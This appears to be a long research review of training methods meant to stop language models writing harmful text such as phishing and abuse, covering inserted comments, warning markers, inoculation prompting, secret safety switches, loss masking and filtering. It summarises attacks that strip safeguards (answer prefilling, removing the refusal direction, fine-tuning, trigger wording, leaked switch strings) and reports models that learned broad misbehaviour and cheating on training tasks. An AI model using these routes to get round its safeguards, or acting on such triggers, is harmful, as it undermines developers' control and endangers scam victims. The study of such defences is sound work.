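Two newer methods keep the original pages and insert comments into them. For Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues inserted a short comment into each page that the SafeLM project's classifier scored 3 or higher, and into an equal amount of harmless text. About 10% of documents received a comment. Each comment is written in the first person, as if by an assistant reading the page, and judges the text so far against a written list of values. The model learns to predict both the page and the comment.

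The largest models had three billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with comments resisted attacks better than those trained on ordinary or filtered data. When the comments appeared throughout pretraining, the models also followed the list of values more closely and made safer choices in moral dilemmas. In smaller experiments, third-person comments and plain summaries of the page did little to make a model follow the values. Maini and colleagues' moral lessons are also in the third person, so they may have the same weakness, although the two projects used different tests.

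When Minder and colleagues trained the models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, the models' values lasted better than their refusals. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with no clear advantage for the models that had read comments from the beginning. Those models kept their lead on values, but the researchers measured values by the probability a model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. A model that picks the honest option may still write a scam when asked.

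Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. A company that controls the training can easily do this, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

Someone with the weights can also find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing and remove it. Doing this made all the models vulnerable. Those trained with comments lost the most resistance, though they also started with the most. Minder and colleagues suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier for an attacker to find and exploit. Models trained on 4chan posts also represent toxicity more clearly, so they may have the same weakness.

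Li, Tang and colleagues used much shorter comments. After every passage of up to 100 words, they inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", adding the category of harm for unsafe passages. They ended the text after any unsafe verdict so that the model would learn to stop there. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way and attacked it by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

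| Where the model learned to give verdicts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining had no benefit without matching post-training, but the two together restrained the model better than post-training alone. The model trained with both also caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with post-training only, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

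However, the protection depends on the model continuing to check itself. When the researchers tested further training, they mixed in 30 of their own examples and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. With these measures, attacks succeeded 7% of the time after harmful training and never after harmless training. Without them, the rates were 79.5% and about 21%.

Phishing would be hard to stop with this method even on a company's own servers. The model checks the request before it answers, but a request for a phishing email needn't mention phishing, as in Czybik and colleagues' experiment. The model next checks after writing up to 100 words, and by then a short phishing email may be finished.

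## Does a warning label or a stated purpose change what the model learns to write?

Minder and colleagues' comments and Li, Tang and colleagues' verdicts come after the text they judge. In conditional training, a developer instead puts a label before a harmful text and keeps the full text in the training data. The model still learns to predict the whole scam or insult, but it also learns that such texts follow a label. The developer then runs the model without the label.

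### One model, two distributions

A model trained this way learns two probability distributions:

p(next token | text so far, marked)

p(next token | text so far, unmarked)

The "marked" distribution describes how harmful texts continue, and the "unmarked" one describes how all other texts continue. An ordinary model sees the same texts without markers, so it learns a mixture of the two:

p(next token | text so far) = p(next token | text so far, marked) × p(marked | text so far) + p(next token | text so far, unmarked) × p(unmarked | text so far).

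Here p(marked | text so far) is the estimated chance, based only on the text so far, that this is one of the harmful texts. Opening with a string of insults raises the estimate, which makes the model more likely to continue with insults. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *Steerable by Design* and point out that this estimate "belongs to whoever writes the context". Running a model on the unmarked side is an attempt to fix the estimate at zero whatever the user writes.

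How well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose 1% of sentences in the training data are harmful, and the labelling program marks 90% of them but also 1% of the harmless ones. About 0.1% of the unmarked sentences would then be harmful, compared with 48% of the marked ones. A model that reproduced these rates exactly would write about a tenth as much harmful text as an ordinary model when run without the marker, but almost fifty times as much as the ordinary model when run with it.

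Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied this method to harmful pretraining data, after others had used markers to control things like style. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" marker before the acceptable sentences and a "bad" marker before the rest. When the model wrote, they started its text with the "good" marker. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they also prevented it from producing either marker itself.

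In 4,096 texts that the models wrote without a prompt, toxicity averaged 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering also reduced toxicity a lot, but the filtered model did worse on a reading test, while the conditionally trained model did slightly better than the ordinary one. None of the tests measured whether a model could recognise abuse, so it is unclear how much the conditionally trained model learned about it from the marked sentences.

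Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would draw out offensive replies, building on its most successful prompts over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its replies kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off, so leaving out the "bad" marker makes abuse much rarer but does not prevent it.

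The markers worked best when they were present from the start of pretraining. In an experiment on leaking personal details, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 with markers throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with markers only in the last half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

### A warning tag inside the text

In their 2025 project, Maini and colleagues inserted a special token as a warning tag at random places inside each harmful passage, until it filled 5% of the positions. They never put it in harmless text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

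Because the tag can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, the model has to keep estimating whether the current text is harmful. A perfect predictor would give the tag a probability of about 5% at every point in harmful text and zero everywhere else. Developers can therefore also use the model to detect harmful text, by checking the probability it gives the tag.

Maini and colleagues used this in a method they call Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search writes several candidate continuations side by side and keeps the most probable. The safe version adds a check at every step:

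1. It extends each candidate with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, it looks up the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probability of a tag.
4. From the other half, it keeps the candidates that are most probable as text, and repeats.

This resembles Yang and Klein's method of steering a writer with a recogniser, except that one model does both jobs.

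After a little training on school mathematics, the model that had seen the tag throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests. When the researchers added the tag only during post-training, the rate was about 30%. Some of that gap probably comes from other differences between the models. The first model was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which had brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tag. The second seems to have had ordinary pretraining, which gave a rate of 38.8%. If so, the tag cut compliance by more than half when it was there from the start, and by about a quarter when it was added late.

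The search also has a weakness when someone asks for a harmful text outright. It always discards half of the candidates and keeps the rest, so if they are all openings of a phishing email, it keeps the ones that look least suspicious, which may be what a phisher wants. The tag also depends on the project's harm scores, so a phishing email polite enough to score 0 would never contain the tag.

### A purpose stated in plain words

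A label can also be an ordinary sentence that gives a reason for the harmful text. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where the assistant always wrote programs with security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this experiment.

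The models then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the rate was about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

Other models were trained on the same insecure programs, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure coding. These models showed almost no broad misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that providing insecure code on request doesn't imply bad intentions, but giving it to someone who wanted a working program does. A model that learns to do the latter may also learn to act like a malicious assistant in general.

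The stated purpose changed what the models learned about how an assistant behaves, but both groups learned to write the insecure code because they trained to predict the same programs. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code at similar rates.

The same would probably be true of phishing emails. If a developer presented each one in the training data as material for a company's security course, the model might be less likely to become deceptive in other conversations. But it would still have trained on the full text of the emails and learned to write one when asked.

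Dubiński and colleagues found that the teaching version also had a hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on it had a misbehaviour rate close to zero on the usual test questions, such as what they think about women and men. When the researchers reworded the questions to sound like the training data, adding a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, the rate rose to 7.1%, and some answers were openly sexist. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

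A model can also learn a marker that nobody meant to insert. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained a poisonous ingredient were all for fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. For someone bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip. If the scams in a training set all mentioned gift cards, gift cards might work as a marker in the same way.

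### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, is a method for training on data that teaches a model something useful along with something developers don't want. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leave it out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to use both. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with the insecure code. This almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, although the models still wrote insecure code without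 the instruction.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training text less surprising. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 50%, the loss on that word falls from about 4.6 to about 0.7. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits, because the instruction already accounts for most of the text.

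Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested harassment directly in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on 24,000 posts and replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, selecting replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Training with four of the five instructions they tried, such as one to write "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less abusive in ordinary use than training without an instruction and then telling it to be respectful. Stronger wording helped more. An instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system didn't work, perhaps because it doesn't describe the abuse.

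Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in the broad misbehaviour that came from models learning to cheat on their training tasks.

### When someone then asks for it

These results show what a model does when nobody asks for the bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues also gave their models the instruction at test time and compared them with models trained on the same data without the instruction.

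| Unwanted behaviour in the training data | Model | Behaviour when someone asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | Qwen 2 | No significant difference |
| Cheating on coding tests | Mixtral | No significant difference |
| Cheating on coding tests | Qwen 2.5 | More |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in reviews | Llama 3 | More |
| Agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics | Gemma | No significant difference |
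| Abusive replies | Qwen 2 | Less |

The Qwen 2.5 model also complied more often with harmful requests in general. The researchers suggest adding refusals to the training data to counter this.

The result for abusive replies looks encouraging, but inoculation also made that model worse at following instructions in general, so it may have written milder abuse because it followed the request less closely. The baseline was also weak, since a model trained on thousands of abusive replies is easy to improve on.

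Tan and colleagues found that instructions could easily bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. Even telling a model that it writes *secure* code could bring back the broad misbehaviour. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models inoculated with the "evil assistant" instruction misbehaved when told to be truth-seeking or honest, although the same instructions did not make the original model misbehave.

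In one experiment, researchers mixed 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a special format from the training data. The researchers then inoculated other models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but they did so almost every time with it. Some also called themselves Hitler after being told never to adopt an unexpected character, probably because the wording was similar to the training instruction.

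Inoculation prompting also requires an instruction that makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour before training begins, and a model that already refuses to write harmful text won't comply. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation failed to suppress hate speech for this reason. They replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model, and trained it to produce the unwanted behaviour. They kept this adapter attached while a second one learned from the mixed data, then discarded the first.

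The adapters suppressed hate speech where the instruction had failed. They also let a model learn French from enciphered text without reliably learning to write the cipher. This is more promising than suppressing a habit, because the model couldn't write the cipher beforehand. The simplest version also left fewer unexpected triggers than an instruction did. But the averages across all nine experiments were too uncertain to show how much better adapters are, and methods that suppressed the bad behaviour more strongly usually lost more of the good behaviour too. Phishing also differs from the cipher, because a model that can write office email already has most of what it needs for phishing, while knowing French doesn't enable a model to write an unusual cipher.

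### The marker as a switch

The obvious objection to all these methods is that a marker that turns harmful writing off can also turn it on. Wang and colleagues argue that with both control tokens and steering, the model still learns to write the harmful text, and anyone with its weights can work out or manipulate the control signals. Their alternative, loss masking, is meant to avoid this.

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, built such a switch on purpose. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give three kinds of answer to every risky request (safe and helpful, harmful, or a refusal), each selected by a different secret string. Across five sets of test requests, some of them harmless, the model gave harmful answers 0.6% of the time with the safe string and 67.8% with the harmful one. They intend the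 harmful setting for a company's own safety testing.

Their design also shows how a developer can keep control of a switch. The company's server adds the string to each conversation, and users never see it. A string of eight lower-case letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so guessing it through a chatbot is impractical. With a random string or none, the model was somewhat less safe than with the right one, but still safer than the model it was built from. A leak would be more dangerous than guessing, because anyone who could put the string in the right place would get the harmful setting.

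Secrecy doesn't stop users from influencing the model through what they write. Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving their model a separate channel for control signals. One part of the model reads a list of features that the next passage should or shouldn't have, and another part writes the text. The writing part can use the signals but can't change them, so a prompt can't overwrite them. In tests, this control withstood prompts designed to defeat it, while similar attacks overcame instructions and activation steering in comparable models. The protection only applies when a developer sets the signals, because the model normally predicts the features itself from the text so far, and anyone with the weights could reverse those settings.

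The case for labels is therefore strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers, and it doesn't depend on the model being unable to write a scam. Users can't choose the label, and most never try to get around it, so a safer default prevents a lot of abusive text that users didn't ask for. Warning labels also seem to help the model's refusals last when the company lets customers train it further for ordinary purposes.

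A purpose stated in plain words is much harder to control. A company can prevent users from entering a special token, but not from typing that they are preparing a class. If the model has learned to write a phishing email after that sentence, anyone can use the sentence to get one, and the company can't block it without also turning away real teachers. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that blocking the exact sentence wouldn't be enough, since similar and even opposite wording can have the same effect.

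The objection is correct for published weights, but its importance depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. An ordinary model trained on the same data can also write the harmful texts, and a few hundred harmful examples were enough to undo most of SafeLM's refusals. The marker saves an attacker that small effort. It may also give him better results, because it picks out the harmful texts from everything else the model has learned. Compared with filtering, labelling helps an attacker most when the harmful text contains knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, such as code for an obscure attack, and helps very little with phishing.

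Labels also help least with phishing, because they work by separating two kinds of text, and phishing emails resemble genuine ones. Even if a program correctly labelled every phishing email in the training data, the model could still imitate the thousands of genuine password notices left unlabelled. Open abuse is easier to separate from other text, which may partly explain why Korbak and colleagues' markers reduced it so much.

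## Can a model be trained to read harmful words without learning to write them?

A warning label doesn't stop a model from learning to write a scam, because the model is still trained to predict every word of the scam. Loss masking lets the model read the harmful words without being trained to predict them. Wang and colleagues built a method called SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate) on this idea.

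### How the loss works

Before training, a classifier labels each token in a document as safe or risky for a model to write. Let *l*ᵢ be 1 if token *i* is risky and 0 if it is safe, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability the model gives to that token after reading everything before it. Training minimises

−Σ [(1 − *l*ᵢ) log *p*ᵢ + *l*ᵢ *f*ᵢ],

summed over all the tokens in the document. A safe token adds the ordinary loss, −log *p*ᵢ. What a risky token adds depends on *f*, and Wang and colleagues tried two versions:

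- In the masked version, *f*ᵢ = 0, so the model gets neither a reward nor a penalty for predicting the risky token.
- In the unlikelihood version, *f*ᵢ = log(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the model gets a penalty of −log(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is about 0.01 if it gave the risky token a probability of 1%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 99%.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the penalty in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models repeating themselves, not to prevent harm. In one model's writing, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing, so they penalised the model for assigning probability to words it had already used.

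In both versions of SLUNG, the risky tokens stay in the text, and the model can use them to predict what comes later. For example, if "pretentious" and "fool" are labelled risky in the sentence "He called her a pretentious fool and she burst into tears", the model can still use them to predict "she burst into tears".

| The model has read | Next word | Masked version | Unlikelihood version |
|---|---|---|---|
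| He called her a | pretentious | No loss | Penalty for expecting it |
| ... a pretentious | fool | No loss | Penalty for expecting it |
| ... pretentious fool | and | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| ... fool and she burst into | tears | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |

The model learns about the insult from the last row. People can burst into tears, laughter or song, so a model that ignored the insult might give "tears" a probability of 40%, for a loss of 0.92. A model that recognised "pretentious fool" as hurtful might give "tears" 80%, for a loss of 0.22. Training therefore pushes the model to learn what the insult means without training it to write the insult.

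Wang and colleagues say that this forces the model to understand the risky text, but the model only has to understand enough to help it predict the safe words. If the sentence had ended "and then they went to lunch", the insult would have helped very little. Even to predict "tears", the model only needs to know that the words hurt, not why.

Masking also makes the model less likely to write the insult, even without a penalty. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 100%, so raising the safe ones lowers the others. Suppose that "He called her a" continues in the training data with "liar" 40% of the time, "genius" 30% and "friend" 30%, and that only "liar" is risky. Ordinary training moves the model towards those percentages. With masking, the loss is lowest when each safe word has the probability

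*q*(word) / (1 − *q*(risky)),

where *q*(word) is the word's share in the data and *q*(risky) is the total share of risky words. "Genius" and "friend" then get 50% each and "liar" gets nothing.

This only works where a safe word could have come next. In the middle of a long masked passage, the model gets no training on what to write. An attacker who supplies the first half of an abusive sentence, as Li, Tang and colleagues did, would put the model in that position, and its continuation would depend on the rest of its training. The unlikelihood version might resist this attack better, because it penalises every word of the passage.

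### The test on abusive text

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on OLMo 1B, whose developers had removed most toxic text from its training data. They repeated the last 4 billion or so tokens of its pretraining, but replaced some of the documents with Reddit discussions that had failed the developers' toxicity filter. These discussions made up 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total.

A classifier then scored each sentence of the Reddit text. It rated 97 million tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. SLUNG can in principle label single words, but in this experiment every token in a sentence got the same label. The researchers compared five versions of the model.

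| Version | Harmless Reddit sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit only | Predicted | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary training | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Masked | Predicted | Read only | Read only |
| Unlikelihood | Predicted | Predicted | Penalised |

They penalised only the definitely toxic sentences because penalising the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. A wrong label does more harm with a penalty than with a mask. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, masking only removes it as a training target, while the penalty trains the model not to write it.

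The researchers trained each version three times. They scored each model's continuations of 2,000 openings for toxicity and used linear probes to test how well it recognised toxic comments from the CivilComments dataset.

The model with ordinary training wrote by far the most toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Training on harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve recognition, so the other models must have improved from seeing the abusive text, not from getting used to Reddit. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the model with ordinary training and wrote much less of it.

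Surprisingly, they did better than a model that had practised predicting the abuse. One possible reason is that an ordinary model uses its activations on an abusive word partly to guess the next abusive word. With masking, those activations help predict only safe words, so they may contain more about what the abuse means for the rest of the conversation.

The abstract's claim that SLUNG improves understanding without increasing generation is slightly too strong. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. With masking, the model kept getting better at recognizing toxic text as they added more, but its own writing also became somewhat more toxic, though much less than with ordinary training. The classifier probably missed some abuse, which the model would then have learned to write.

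The unlikelihood penalty also seems to have made the model a little worse at writing Reddit-like text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 17.9 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.1 for the masked model. The two models performed about equally well on OLMo's usual kind of text.

The generation test was also fairly easy to pass. Each model wrote one continuation per opening and always chose its most probable next token. The test might give the same result whether masking cut the probability of an insult from 40% to 4% or only to 30%, because some other word could be the most probable in both cases. Welbl and colleagues took 25 samples per opening, which is much more likely to reveal abuse that a model writes only occasionally.

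### The test on invented authors

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, so it couldn't have known them already. They labelled only the authors' names as risky. They wanted the model to answer questions about an author without writing the name, as a stand-in for learning from copyrighted text without reproducing it.

They trained the model on the answers from a question-and-answer dataset, then asked it the questions. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was fully or partly correct.

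| Training | Replies with a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The masked model could have done the same, but it wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject. Wang and colleagues thought this was notable because nothing had penalised the names, but it follows from the masking formula. Many answers began with a name and others with a word like "she" or "critics", and the model practised only the second kind of opening.

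The masked model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model with ordinary training. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since some correct answers include a name, and a reply that omits it can't be fully correct. But the masked model was right about six times as often as the untrained one, so it had learned to connect facts with names it rarely wrote.

This is the clearest evidence that masking can separate the two abilities, but names are an unusually easy case. Each is a short, distinctive string that a pronoun can almost always replace, whereas a scammer's request for money has no harmless substitute that serves the same purpose.

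Masking also seems to work well on a token that the developer inserts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models read a special marker throughout a late stage of pretraining. The main version masked the loss on the marker, so the models learned to react to it but not to write it. After further training on risky advice, the masked model behaved much more safely in ordinary use than one that had also learned to predict the marker. Nobody yet knows why masking made such a difference.

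### What happens when someone asks

Neither of Wang and colleagues' experiments tested whether a model would write something harmful on request. They post-trained the abuse models on 150,000 example conversations, but then only repeated the same two tests, on which SLUNG still gave the best combination of results. The invented-authors experiment has a similar gap, because it counted names in replies to ordinary questions and included no attempts to extract them.

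Wang and colleagues left resistance to attack for later work, along with training a model this way from scratch. They argue that SLUNG stops a model from "ever learning to generate" the unwanted text, whereas refusal training tries to suppress an ability the model already has. If that is right, the ability should be hard to restore. But the masked model can read the names and connect them with facts, and it could already copy words from a prompt before the training began, so a little ordinary training would probably make it write the names again.

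### Masking words or removing them

The best evidence on how well masking resists further training comes from an experiment on medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew little about medicine but remained good at other subjects, including biology. They chose medicine because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous.

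They compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual tokens. In one, they masked the loss on medical tokens, as in SLUNG. In the other, which they call removal, they also replaced each medical token with a "hidden" token so that the model couldn't read it.

Filtering single tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents that the document filter flagged weren't medical. A filter that drops whole documents therefore has to either leave in a lot of medical text or remove a lot of non-medical text.

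The effect of removal was large and grew with the size of the model. The largest model with removal predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Matching the largest model with document filtering would have taken about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing, while their scores in most other subjects barely changed.

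Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning, which disrupts a finished model's knowledge of a subject. They also trained each filtered model to refuse medical questions and answer other questions.

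| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (unlearning = 1) | Refusal of medical questions after refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 | Only slightly more often than other questions |
| Masking | 3 | Slightly less often than the unfiltered model |
| Removal | 13 | About twice as often as the unfiltered model |

Masking was better than document filtering, but an attacker could undo it with less than a quarter of the text needed to undo removal. Rathi and Radford had anticipated this kind of problem. A model that can still read the medical words may build useful representations of them, which would speed up later training. They regard this as a drawback, but Wang and colleagues use masking so that the model will learn such representations. A model that understands harmful text well can probably also learn to write it more quickly.

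The masked medical model didn't understand medicine in any useful sense, though. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, it listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. It had read the word "botulism" during training, but it hadn't been trained to write the medical words that an explanation needs. If a developer masked every sentence about fraud, including the warnings, the model would be similarly unable to explain a scam. Developers should mask only the scams, not the explanations.

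Masking that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the beginning. A developer who switches to SLUNG halfway through training therefore can't expect the full benefit.

The refusal results should be read with some caution. The models with removal learned to refuse very well, although many researchers had expected that a model would have to know about a subject to refuse questions on it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the models only had to distinguish words they had practised from words they hadn't. Small filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

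This shortcut probably won't work for abuse. As Rathi and Radford point out, a model that has seen no toxic text has still seen most of its words in harmless settings. The shortcut is even less likely to work for phishing, because a model has learned to write nearly every word of a phishing email from thousands of ordinary ones.

### Penalising a subject during pretraining

In a later experiment on medicine, Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) tested whether an active penalty makes the missing ability harder to restore. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the ordinary training data. After every 50 training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

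They measured how much medical text each model needed to get back to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives the amounts relative to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 1 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

The penalty helped a great deal, and more so in larger models, but restoring a penalised model still took very little data. The largest needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining data. For a subject like phishing, where examples are easy to collect, that would hardly delay an attacker.

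Removal also looks less impressive here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where undoing it took almost nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, judging by their figures. Their largest model was bigger, and the two teams chose how much to filter in different ways. Multiples like these probably depend too much on experimental details to be useful for predicting how a much larger model would behave.

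Glarou and Jaggi's penalty is harsher than the unlikelihood penalty in SLUNG. The unlikelihood penalty lowers a risky token's score in proportion to *p*, the probability the model currently gives that token, so it weakens as the token becomes unlikely. Glarou and Jaggi's penalty lowers the score in proportion to 1 − *p*, so it is strongest for tokens that are already unlikely. This may be one reason its effect is hard to undo. It worked better than the six alternatives they tried, including one that stopped once a token was less likely than a random guess, but they didn't compare it with the unlikelihood penalty.

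Glarou and Jaggi also had a different aim. They wanted a model that didn't know medicine, and their largest model became much worse at predicting the right answers to medical questions. SLUNG keeps training the model on the safe text that follows the risky text, so that the model learns what the risky text means. A developer could combine a harsh penalty with training on that safe text, but nobody has tested whether the resulting model would both understand scams and resist retraining.

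### Texts with no risky words

All methods that work on single tokens need a way to decide which tokens are risky. Insults suit these methods because many are insulting in almost any context. But most of a phishing email contains no risky words, as in the sentence "Your password expires tomorrow."

To label medical text, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features people can describe, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" therefore counts as medical, though "insert" is an ordinary word. But the method has to start from a word clearly tied to the topic, like "catheter", and a polite phishing email may not contain one.

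*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that trains one model on harmful text and another on useful text, then masks the tokens to which the first model assigns a much higher probability than the second. Because the method doesn't rely on obviously risky words, it could catch subtler signs, such as an unusual way of asking for a payment.

However, the evidence in a scam may be spread too thinly for any token to stand out. Suppose each of an email's 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the harmful model. The whole email is then about 131 times as likely under that model (1.05^100), which is strong evidence that it is phishing. But a method that masks only tokens at least twice as likely would mask none of them.

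The alternative is to mask the whole text, much as Wang and colleagues masked whole sentences. The model can then learn from the masked text only if safe text follows it. If a page contains only a phishing email, masking the email has the same effect on what the model learns as deleting it. Minder and colleagues used this as their version of filtering. They masked every token in the harmful documents but kept the documents in place so that the models' training data stayed matched.

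They also trained a version of their smaller model with the harmful documents masked, so that it learned to predict only the first-person comments inserted in them. This is SLUNG applied to whole documents, with the comments as the safe text. This version was slightly more resistant to attacks than a model with ordinary pretraining, but the two followed the written list of values about equally well. The standard version, which predicted both the documents and the comments, did better on both tests.

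That result is somewhat discouraging, because masking the documents removed much of the benefit of the comments. But Minder and colleagues didn't test whether either model could recognise a scam or explain how it works. Their comments also judged the documents against a list of values, which may teach a model less about fraud than an explanation of how a scam works would.

Some harmful texts already come with safe text that depends on them:

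- People post suspicious emails on forums and ask whether they are real, and others explain what gives them away.
- Fact-checkers quote a false news story and then show what is wrong with it.
- Security researchers publish malicious code along with an analysis of what it does.
- A conversation between a scammer and a victim alternates between the two, so a developer could mask the scammer's messages and train on the victim's replies.

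A developer could mask the quoted material and train on the rest. To predict the explanation, the model would have to work out what is wrong with the email. That is closer to what people want from the model than predicting that someone will burst into tears. The scam conversations are riskier because a model that can predict a victim's reply can also predict which message will get the reply a scammer wants. An attacker could use it to choose between drafts from another model.

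Masking would still do little to stop a model from writing phishing emails, because the model is still trained to write genuine password notices. In the example with "liar", masking worked because the risky word differed from the safe ones. When the risky and safe texts are the same, masking the risky copies leaves the model just as likely to write that text.

A penalty on whole documents doesn't depend on finding risky words either, and in medicine it worked slightly better than a penalty on single tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, undoing the document penalty took 3.05 times as much text as undoing document filtering. For two versions that penalised only medical tokens, it took between 2.4 and 2.9 times as much. But the penalised documents were full of medical terms, and the penalty still damaged the model's knowledge of biology more than its knowledge of other subjects.

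The subject closest to phishing is business email. A penalty on every phishing email would train the model not to write sentences about expiring passwords and unpaid invoices, while ordinary training on genuine emails would teach it to write the same sentences. The model might get worse at office correspondence and still be able to write a convincing phishing email.

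## Who needs a model that can write these texts, and can it tell who is asking?

Training a model not to write phishing emails may make it worse at office correspondence. It would also hinder people who want phishing emails for good reasons. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a security company that may want a model to write phishing emails so that it can train software to detect them. But scammers could use the same ability to cheat people.

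### Legitimate requests

Security training is the clearest case where an honest user needs a finished harmful text. A phishing drill only works if the email could fool someone, so an explanation of phishing isn't enough. The German university where Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment already trained its staff with fake phishing emails, and models wrote most of the ones used in the experiment.

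People who build scam detectors can often collect real examples, because criminals send so many. Generated examples help more with scams that filters don't yet catch. For example, Gressel and colleagues tested commercial filters on romance-baiting conversations they generated. If no model would write such conversations, the researchers would probably have needed real ones from victims.

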